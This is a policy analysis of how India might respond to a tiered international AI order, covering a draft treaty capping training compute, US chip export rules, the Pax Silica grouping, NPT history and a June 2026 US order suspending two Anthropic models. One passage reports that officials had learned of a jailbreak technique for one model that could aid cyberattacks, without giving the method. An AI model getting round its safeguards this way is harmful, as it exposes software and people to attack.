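# India's stance toward a tiered international AI order

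## What a tiered AI order is and what it would ask of India

A tiered AI order is an arrangement, by treaty or by export control, that gives some states fuller rights than others to build or use the most capable AI. No complete order of this kind exists, but the United States has tried parts of one, and researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further. India is hard to fit into any of these arrangements. It stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the best-known tiered order, and its foreign policy rests on strategic autonomy, the principle that India should stay free to make its own choices without binding alignment with any one power.

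Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Training one takes a great deal of processing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips called GPUs. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, which most proposals use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ of these per second, so a single H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers get there in days or weeks by running thousands of chips together. Governments that want to control AI therefore focus on chips, which are expensive, made by few firms, and hard to hide in such large numbers.

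### Three forms

A tiered order can take the form of a treaty with unequal duties. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other members forgo them in return for peaceful nuclear technology. A trade like this, in which states give up a dangerous technology for benefits such as access or security, is called a nonproliferation bargain. A state that stays outside an agreement its drafters want it to join is called a holdout.

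Export controls can also rank countries. The US government's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 sorted them into three groups by how freely they could buy AI chips. A government can instead control who may use a new model. The US Commerce Department did something close to this in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

For India, these differ in consent and speed. A treaty binds India only if India signs, at least in principle (the draft below strains that principle), while export controls do not need India's consent. Export controls also work slowly, because chips already in an Indian data centre keep running until they wear out or fall behind, whereas a foreign company can take just an afternoon to switch off a model it hosts on its own servers. Two responses to this exposure recur in Indian debate. An access guarantee is a promise that a state will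 be able to keep using foreign models or chips once it has them. Sovereign AI is AI whose data, compute, models or rules a state controls well enough that foreigners cannot switch it off.

### The MIRI draft as India would meet it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers can do it safely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist yet.

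They argue for a worldwide rule because others could catch up during a narrower pause. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest actor would probably catch up within a couple of years. So the treaty has to cover countries that are some way behind today, and the argument for including India holds whether or not India ever intends to build a frontier model.

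The draft's main limits are on training. Members ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need permission before training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and below 10²² they don't have to notify anyone. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. The 10²⁴ ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year.

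Indian laboratories would probably feel the middle band most. Sixteen H100s, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, can reach 10²² FLOP in roughly a week, and 1,600 of them would hit the 10²⁴ ceiling in the same time. Anyone planning a run in this band would have to submit the training code, open the training data to supervised inspection, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from on-site inspectors representing the United States and China, either of whom could refuse. A company in Bengaluru training a mid-sized model for Indian languages would therefore need a Chinese inspector's written approval. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions, including some above the ceiling, for uses it considers safe. The stated examples are medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

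Chips would also be supervised. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that India had declared to the technical body. India would get 120 days to find and register all such clusters, would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners would keep their hardware. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would continuously monitor how the chips were used, though foreigners would have less physical access to sensitive sites. This monitoring is the AI version of nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check whether a state keeps a technology to its permitted uses. One method on the draft's list would also let the treaty's leaders remotely disable chips, including those in India, if they could not verify compliance.

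The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. In a follow-up essay on countries that stay out, MIRI writes that members would have to legally bar their own people from funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or otherwise enabling the banned research anywhere in the world. India has so many AI engineers that this might be harder to enforce there than the ceiling on training.

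### Equal duties, unequal control

On paper, these duties are nearly the same for every member. American and Chinese companies would face the same ceiling and register the same clusters, and they would give up far more because they have frontier programmes to stop. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) uses this point to argue against the comparison with nonproliferation. Nonproliferation tries to keep something dangerous out of the wrong hands, while the MIRI plan would stop anyone, including the superpowers, from creating it.

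The treaty's top body is an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The two must agree before the council acts, and each can veto decisions of the technical body. Together they appoint its head, approve challenge inspections (visits to sites under suspicion) and set the budget, which they also fund. The technical body would share information about declared training runs with those two governments to support their own checks, and the clause does not provide for sharing it with other members. A state that wanted to buy machinery for making AI chips would need the consent of both the United States and China.

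The council can add members. Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power or particular leverage over AI may win seats, but deliberately leave open which ones. Until India won a seat, it could join the council's deliberations only by invitation and could not vote.

Any freeze also creates a less visible inequality by preserving countries' existing positions. Members could keep running existing models, and most of the largest are American or Chinese. A country that had never trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP would give up the chance to do so, possibly for decades, according to the MIRI draft. The draft's prohibitions are therefore not tiered, but its management is, and so are some of its effects. An Indian negotiator would probably turn first to the article on the council.

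### Staying out, and getting out

Refusing to join would restrict India's access to chips. Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to any non-member. They would also need authorisation to sell a non-member any other advanced chip, which the draft defines as one made on a 28-nanometre process or finer. This includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member states through the cloud, although Scher and colleagues note that members could cut this off too, along with access to AI models.

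MIRI would add import bans on AI services developed in non-member countries. These bans may be the more serious threat to India, which earns a large share of its export income from software services. Penalties against any state credibly moving toward superintelligence, member or not, would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations to the seizure or disabling of hardware. A footnote to the draft names India, Pakistan and Israel as countries that acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and compares a non-signatory's superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A treaty enforced this way would affect India without its consent, as export controls do.

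Members would also get real benefits. Their chip purchases would carry a presumption of approval, MIRI suggests giving them access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs.

A member that decided to leave would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and would still face the same penalties afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes an easier exit from a similar compute ceiling. His treaty would have a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would write conditions for loosening the limits. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far. Members would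 need that time to stay ahead if a non-signatory that had been well behind acquired enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit and started building. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China sign while some others may not. On that assumption India would start outside the treaty and could easily be the country that triggers the exit clause. He also warns that a treaty is more likely to be violated if it leaves its members too little sovereignty, which applies with some force to India because of its attachment to strategic autonomy.

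### Middle powers first

The United States and China, which would lead the MIRI coalition, have so far agreed to talk. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The outcomes he listed did not include a limit on training. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

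Under another proposal, middle powers, meaning states with some influence but no realistic chance of winning the AI race, would bind themselves by treaty first. The treaty would take effect once its signatories held at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Members would then control exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. As an outsider crossed successive red lines in AI research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. Members would act together so that the target could not easily retaliate against one of them. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence.

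The argument for a coalition is that a middle power acting alone can neither match the leaders nor stop them, so it can only align with one superpower and hope that its sovereignty survives that superpower's victory. A coalition would give it bargaining power. The disadvantages of staying out grow as more countries join, and at some point each superpower could badly damage the other by joining. The plan's proponents admit that timing is its weak point, because a government convinced that superintelligence is within reach might accept even total isolation for a while.

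For monitoring, the coalition could adopt rules like those in the MIRI draft, though it would have to rewrite the clause that gives American and Chinese inspectors the power of approval. India would have a say as a founding member and would not be subject to a superpower veto. In exchange, it would have to help punish the United States and China on a schedule it could not change alone, which would also be a form of binding alignment, though with a group of countries.

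India matters to both designs more for its population, engineers and hardware than for its own AI models. It has more than a sixth of the world's people, so it could by itself bring a middle-power coalition most of the way to the population threshold, although it would add less than 4 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates. The risk to a coalition led by the United States and China is that India stays out. MIRI worries about researchers who move beyond the treaty's reach, firms that send forbidden work offshore, and non-members that hold their own hardware. India has the engineers, and it is adding hardware through the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme begun in 2024 to subsidise compute, models, data and skills. A refusal to join would be credible because India has refused a tiered treaty before and later won an exception to it.

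### Who would decide, and what they have said

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, and the Ministry of External Affairs, which represents India abroad, would do most of the work. Neither could commit the country alone, because treaties go to the Union Cabinet, which the prime minister chairs. Parliament gets involved mainly when a treaty needs new domestic law, as a permit system for training runs almost certainly would.

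No Indian government statement for or against a treaty limiting frontier AI has come to light, though there may be one in parliamentary answers or foreign ministry briefings. The closest public remark is about India's own AI work. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading laboratories had called for a slowdown, reporters asked whether India would slow down too. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) quotes unnamed IT ministry sources as replying that India was not at the frontier, so "there is no reason we should pause any of our research". They added that India had never necessarily intended to build frontier models. The remark could mean either that India would give up little under a ceiling, or that it sees frontier risk as somebody else's problem and would resent the inspectors.

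Ministers' public statements fit the same pattern. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, repeated in November that he wants India to become the world's AI application capital, according to Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026). In October he promised domestic rules centred on safety, deepfakes and harm to users, and said a consultation paper would appear within a month, as The New Indian Express reported in *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and his ministry, MeitY, was citing developments in advanced AI models as a reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Perhaps the ministry is starting to see frontier AI as a less distant concern.

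The junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a UN meeting in Geneva in July that global talks on AI governance must take place at the United Nations, and that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) records no mention of limits on frontier models. Both points are hard to reconcile with a council of two, but he was not responding to a proposal for one, so any judgement about how India would respond has to rest on precedent and its conduct so far.

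## How the United States has ranked India's access to chips and models

The nearest precedent for a tiered AI order is the US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which put India in the second of three groups of countries. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May, two days before exporters had to comply with it, and has since decided on access more informally. India joined a US-led technology grouping in February 2026, but less than four months later the US government barred all foreigners, including Indians, from two of the world's most capable AI models.

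### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Framework came out in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its purpose was to keep critical technology from moving offshore and to have the world's AI run on "American rails". Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, had restricted advanced AI chips mainly for China, Russia and other countries of concern. India was not one of them. Under the framework, exporters would need a licence to send such chips anywhere, and their chances of getting a licence or an exemption would depend on the buyer's country.

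The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives two criteria for choosing them: their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from leaking, and their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. Companies based in these countries could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they met certain conditions. The old restrictions continued for the bottom group, which consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia.

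India was in the middle group with every other country not placed in the groups above or below, including Israel, Poland and Singapore, so its placement is hard to read as a judgment on India in particular. In about as plain a statement of a tiered AI order as any government has published, the bureau said it wanted countries in this group to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

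The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. The bureau required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and would normally refuse one for buyers in India. An American company could still store its own model in an Indian data centre if it met security conditions. The rule did not restrict models with published weights.

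A less noticed clause would have applied to models that Indians built themselves. If a company in Hyderabad had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train an unpublished model on Nvidia chips, the weights would have come under US export rules because American technology had gone into the chips. The company would have needed a US licence to send its own model to a customer in Brazil, for example, unless an equally capable open model already existed.

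Indian companies could still use even the most advanced American models over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software call a model on the developer's servers. The bureau placed no new restrictions on this access and presented it as the way for the rest of the world to benefit from frontier AI. The Commerce Department cut off this access seventeen months later.

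### What 50,000 chips would have meant

The rule limits total processing performance (TPP) rather than the number of chips. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Through one of several routes, each country in the middle group could receive a total of 790 million TPP between 2025 and the end of 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this allocation equals almost exactly 50,000 H100s, which matches the 50,000-chip limit that Indian coverage settled on.

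Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000...*, put Nvidia's newer B200 at a little over twice the H100's score, so the same allowance would have covered only about 22,000 B200s. The bureau would presume approval for licences up to the limit and refuse any beyond it. If India gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips, the bureau could as much as double the limit, to about 100,000 H100s.

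The Bureau of Industry and Security could also approve a data-centre company in advance as a "validated end user", which would no longer need a licence for each order. A national authorisation covered a company's data centres in one country, up to a cap that rose every quarter until 2027. A universal authorisation, open only to companies based in the top group, covered data centres in most of the world. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips bought under either authorisation would not count against the host country's limit.

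| Route | Who could use it in India | Limit in the rule | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Any eligible buyer | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025–2027 | About 50,000, or up to 100,000 with government assurances |
| National authorisation | An approved data-centre company | Per company: 1,582.5 million TPP at the end of 2025, 4,272.75 million at the end of 2026, 5,064 million in 2027 | About 100,000, then 270,000, then 320,000 |
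| Universal authorisation | An approved company based in the top group | 7 percent of the company's own AI computing power in any one middle-group country | Depends on the company |
| Small orders | Any one eligible buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 a year |

Sahu and Rao's figures match the rule, though their 100,000 for 2025 is the allowance for the last quarter. An approved company would have started the year at about 40,000.

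If one Indian company had bought all 50,000 chips allowed under the country limit and run them as a single cluster at 40 percent of full speed, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. The bureau's concern about model weights began at that level, which is a hundred times the training ceiling in MIRI's draft. In practice, the allowance would have gone to whoever applied first, and every Indian university, start-up and bank that wanted more than a small order would have drawn on the same pool.

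If two Indian data-centre companies had won national authorisations by the end of 2026, each could have had 270,000 H100s in the country. An American cloud company with a universal authorisation and the equivalent of a million H100s could have had another 70,000 there. With the 50,000 allowed under ordinary licences, India could have hosted 660,000 H100s, or 13 times the headline figure, excluding small orders. The IndiaAI Mission was then planning for 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs.

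That total depends on approvals that Washington could have withheld. Applicants faced a review by several US agencies, had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its own sensitive cloud data, and had to keep their supply chains independent of China. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that any Indian company would be approved without a deal between the two governments. They also expected approved companies to become so dependent on American hardware that switching to Chinese chips later would be costly. The bureau set the quarterly caps about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need, so an approved Indian company would have had plenty of chips but still have stayed a generation behind.

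The size of the chip caps was never the main problem for India. *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed*, from the Takshashila Institution, the Bengaluru think tank where Sahu and Rao also published, concedes that the caps were far above Indian demand and that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years. It objects to the framework on grounds of autonomy and investment. Multinationals run large engineering offices in India, and those offices might have had to seek authorisation for chips that a sister office in Dublin could order without it. Companies might then have moved their most advanced work, and the people who do it, to countries in the top group. This forecast seems reasonable, though the rule was never enforced.

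### What remained after the repeal

The Commerce Department announced the repeal on 13 May 2025, arguing that the framework would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

On the same day, the department issued guidance that also applies to India. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) reports that the department treats Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips as off limits to everyone, American or not. An Indian data centre that installed them could break US export rules without dealing with any American company. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists two more documents, on the use of chips to train AI models and on the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers. India was no longer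 in the middle group, but its main alternative to American chips had become legally risky.

The Trump administration announced the repeal of the Diffusion Framework, but it seems to have stopped using the country limits without deleting all of the text behind them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) revised its rules on China in January 2026, it amended a paragraph that the framework had created. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade rules, still referred in August 2026 to countries "subject to a per-country TPP allocation". A later administration could presumably revive the limits faster than it could write new ones.

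No published ranking has replaced the old one. Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits...* describes ad hoc licence reviews, largely under the personal control of one senior official and without published criteria. The licensing bureau had lost a fifth of its staff in a year, and semiconductor associations complained that approvals that once took weeks were taking months. India's formal status doesn't make its rank much clearer. The United States named it a "Major Defense Partner" in 2016 and two years later gave it licence-free access to many military and dual-use technologies, but the licences it does need still tend to take longer than an ally's.

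Opinions differ on how much this hurts India. Takshashila wrote after the repeal that Indian companies could now buy all the chips they needed, and suggested the government could spend less effort on procuring GPUs. About a year later, Just Security described Indian firms as "starving for compute access". Neither gives a count of the Indian orders that Washington has delayed or refused. The controls that came before the framework barely affected India, so the shortage may be due more to a lack of money and electricity than to licensing.

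U.S. treatment of China also showed that a country's place in the old groups had become a poor guide to the deal it might get. The January 2026 rule let exporters apply to sell China chips of roughly the H200's class, one step above the H100, and replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Just Security, President Trump traveled to Beijing with Nvidia's chief executive to arrange more chip sales, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio brought no such offer when he visited New Delhi.

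### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

Pax Silica is the Trump administration's attempt to organise friendly countries around the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. India neither signed nor took part when the first members adopted the declaration in December 2025, and some worried that it had missed its chance to help shape the semiconductor supply chain (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In January 2026 the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, said that India would be invited. India signed on 20 February, the last day of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi.

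The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long and contains almost nothing a court could enforce. It uses verbs such as "encourage", "support", "seek" and "intend". The signatories intend to take complementary action, "as appropriate", against practices such as dumping, and they recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies from undue access. An American official could cite the language on sensitive technologies when asking India to stop chips from reaching Russia or China through its territory, though the declaration has no procedure for this.

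The declaration's signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of technology shaping the AI economy. This promise is weak, and the declaration doesn't define who counts as a trusted partner, who decides, or what happens if one member cuts off another. It contains no chip quota and no exemption from licensing. It also requires little of India in return. India accepted no limit on its own models, no ban on Chinese suppliers (the text never names China), and no duty to leave other groupings.

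India and the United States issued a second text with it, a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, reprinted in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026). Most of it is equally noncommittal. The two governments intend to cooperate on "access to compute and processors for AI", encourage investment in data centres, and support work on models and applications. The statement contains no quantities, dates or provisions for keeping a service running once India depends on it.

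The statement's firmest wording is on regulation, where both sides "pledge" to adopt rules that advance innovation and promote investment. They also want to move beyond "the paralysis of fear", and they describe failure to lead in AI, rather than the advance of AI, as a significant risk to the free world. None of this would legally stop India from joining a treaty to limit frontier training, but if Indian or American diplomats ever argued for one, others would quote the statement against them.

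At a second Pax Silica summit, in Washington in June, 35 countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It isn't clear whether India, which already had its own version, was one of them. The joint statement leaves out the lines in India's version about fear and the free world. It adds a plan to explore exporting AI technology jointly and an intention to "expand access to AI compute", again without a guarantee.

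The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) argues that in February Washington gained a large market and engineering depth for its AI strategy, while India gained a route to more advanced AI. It also quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, who presented the two initiatives as a joint rejection of "weaponised dependency", by which he seems to have meant dependence on China. By the summer, Indian officials were worried about depending on a different supplier.

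### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public in early June. A sister model, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and was meant for selected institutions doing cybersecurity work. In a letter on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend use of both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

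The order took effect immediately. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models kept running.

The dispute was about the safeguards on one company's model, Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round them, or "jailbreak" the model, and feared it could be used in cyberattacks. The company replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a lawful, transparent process based on technical facts. Nobody outside the government can fully judge the security case, because the letter gave no details.

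The order distinguished between American nationals and everyone else, so an Indian bank had the same standing as a British or Japanese one, although Britain and Japan had been in the top group of the Diffusion Framework. Membership of Pax Silica made no visible difference to any of them. India had done nothing to cause the cutoff and could not have avoided it by behaving better.

India was still unusually exposed because so many Indian citizens work for American technology companies and Indian software firms build on American models. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT services company, has a partnership with Anthropic to give 50,000 of its own employees access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and to build products on it for banks and government bodies. In June, work on the older Claude models could continue, but a product that relied on Fable 5 stopped without warning.

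Washington eased its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Four days later, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Access returned worldwide on 1 July.

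MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, links the decision to Anthropic's agreement to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. India had complained by then, but none of these accounts attributes the decision to foreign pressure.

### The assurance India says it received

The second Pax Silica summit took place during the shutdown, and India used it to complain. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, led the Indian delegation. According to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), a 25 June report by the Indian news agency ANI, he said India had asked the Americans what worried them and how they could be a reliable source of technology in future. He argued that if India was going to build on these models, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs".

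He gave two slightly different accounts of the answer. He told ANI that the Americans would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". To the South China Morning Post, he described an understanding that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). He added that he thought this was an assurance.

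The version of the promise he gave ANI would lapse if Washington stopped regarding India as a trusted partner. The version he gave Seth covers whatever India already has, whoever its friends are, but not the next model. Neither version covers what would happen if the United States found a security flaw in a model that Indians were already using, as had just happened.

"Trusted partners" is also ambiguous. In the Pax Silica declaration, it seems to cover countries and their suppliers. Lutnick used nearly the same words the day after Krishnan spoke, but he meant organisations that his department had approved to use Mythos 5. India could therefore be a trusted partner in the diplomatic sense while Indian companies were still waiting for permission to use the model.

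On the public record, India has only an oral assurance, which only the Indian side has described. The two governments may have exchanged something in private, but no written version is known. Krishnan spoke of an understanding and of something US officials had "mentioned", and he didn't refer to a document. Helberg was vaguer in public. In ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026), he calls the talks "very sensitive national security discussions", says each side understands the other, and promises a gradual and measured approach to releasing Anthropic's models safely, but he doesn't repeat the words Krishnan reported.

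Indian officials don't seem to have relied on it alone. In the same report, dated 30 June, unnamed government sources say that the United States wants to place some restrictions on AI before it becomes widely distributed. They add that India is supporting its own models to gain strategic autonomy in technology. According to the South Asian Herald (2026), Krishnan had also warned in Washington against depending too much on any one country or supplier for critical technology. He was speaking at a summit whose organisers had China in mind.

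### Release controls and access by December 2026

The June order was an emergency measure against one company. Washington has since moved towards reviewing models before their release. Krishnan told Seth that the Americans were considering an internal review of this kind. At the administration's request, OpenAI had already limited the initial release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved.

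The formal basis is a June executive order that calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice. The events of June support that view, because a company that has seen the government shut down a rival's product within hours is unlikely to treat a request as optional. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of the arrangement. Indian officials therefore can't tell from public documents whether a reviewer may approve a model for Americans but hold it back from others, or whether a partner government would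 get any notice.

Access has since returned to normal for ordinary users in India. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general release in September and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Versions 5.2 of both followed in November. No second cutoff by nationality is publicly known. The sharper distinction now is between organisations that can get the restricted models and those that can't, and no public list shows how many Indian organisations have access.

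India has better access to chips, at least on paper, than it had under the Biden administration's framework, because its purchases no longer count against a national limit. But it has lost some freedom to use frontier models. The framework denied India the models' weights but let Indians use the models over the internet. Since June 2026, that use has depended on American security reviews, and no case has yet tested what Washington told Krishnan.

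## The case for refusing a lower tier

Indians who want their country to refuse a lower rank in AI can draw on its experience with nuclear weapons. They can argue that ranks introduced as an emergency measure become permanent, that the states at the top don't keep their promises, and that a country that can't buy a technology learns to make it. History supports the first claim well and the second in part. The third held for some technologies but looks doubtful for AI, because India imports its AI chips.

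### The line at 1967

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the treaty has no procedure for moving to the higher tier. Any amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so each of them can block a change to the tiers.

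The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required the lower rank, the non-nuclear-weapon states, to give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. The upper rank, the nuclear-weapon states, promised not to hand weapons to others and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set them no deadline and did not require them to accept inspections. All parties kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

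The Diffusion Framework's offer of frontier models without their weights closely resembled an offer the nuclear powers made during the NPT negotiations. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use nuclear explosions for civilian work such as digging canals, and the nuclear powers offered to provide the explosions cheaply as a service while keeping the devices to themselves. *NPT@50*, from the New Delhi defence think tank IDSA, recounts that India's delegate, M. A. Husain, called this "atomic apartheid" and an "atomic commercial super-monopoly".

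The UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The roll call published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, lists India among the abstainers, with Brazil, Argentina and France. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the press, "Aid or no aid, India will not sign", according to The Wire, an Indian news site. She wasn't yet committed to building a bomb. A year earlier she had told Parliament that building one would mean an arms race, which might weaken India by burdening its economy.

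### What officials wrote in private

India publicly complained that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was discriminatory. India argued that the treaty did nothing to limit the growth of existing arsenals ("vertical proliferation"), had no firm link to disarmament, hampered peaceful nuclear work and required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons.

Husain (1968) conceded in a top-secret April note, *NPT and Security Assurances*, that most countries thought vertical proliferation belonged in a different treaty. He wrote that India could keep using the vertical proliferation argument to justify its refusal, but should know that its posture was "purely tactical". He also advised against overplaying the threat from China, because if China looked like the main reason for refusing, the nuclear powers might offer India better security guarantees and remove its excuse.

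The prime minister's secretary, P. N. Haksar, turned this advice into orders for the delegation. His *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968) told it to vote for any amendment that strengthened disarmament and then explain that the amendment didn't go far enough. IDSA concludes that the government had decided to refuse before it saw the final draft, and that its idealism masked a national interest in keeping the nuclear option open. In his own, less cynical note, Haksar told Gandhi that the refusal was not simply about keeping options open, that nuclear weapons were neither necessary nor desirable for India, and that signing would give a false impression of progress.

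Better terms would probably not have persuaded India to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Anyone drafting an AI treaty should be wary of assuming that India will join if the treaty meets its public objections. The comparison is limited, though, because India had a nuclear weapons option to protect in 1968, and it isn't clear that it has an equivalent option in frontier AI.

### Singh's case against "nuclear apartheid"

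India set off its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. It did not test again until May 1998, when it carried out five tests in three days and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and soon to be foreign minister, defended the tests in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. His article is still the fullest statement of the case against accepting a lower rank.

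Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, starts from the premise that all states have equally legitimate security needs. He asks why nuclear deterrence wouldn't work for India if it works for Western countries. Russia and the NATO countries had nuclear protection, as did Japan, South Korea and Australia under the American umbrella, and China had its own weapons. That left Africa and southern Asia without such protection. Singh called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

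A critic in Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, countered that India was safer in early 1998 than it had been ten years before, partly because its relations with China had improved, and that its own doctrine had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". Pakistan tested its own weapons within weeks of India's tests, so it is hard to see how the tests made India safer.

The premise carries over to AI only if frontier AI protects the state that has it. This is plausible for cyber defence, where a country without the best models may find its software flaws later than its attackers do. It is much less plausible for superintelligence if MIRI is right that building it would cause human extinction. An Indian government that agreed with MIRI would see no benefit in an equal right to build it.

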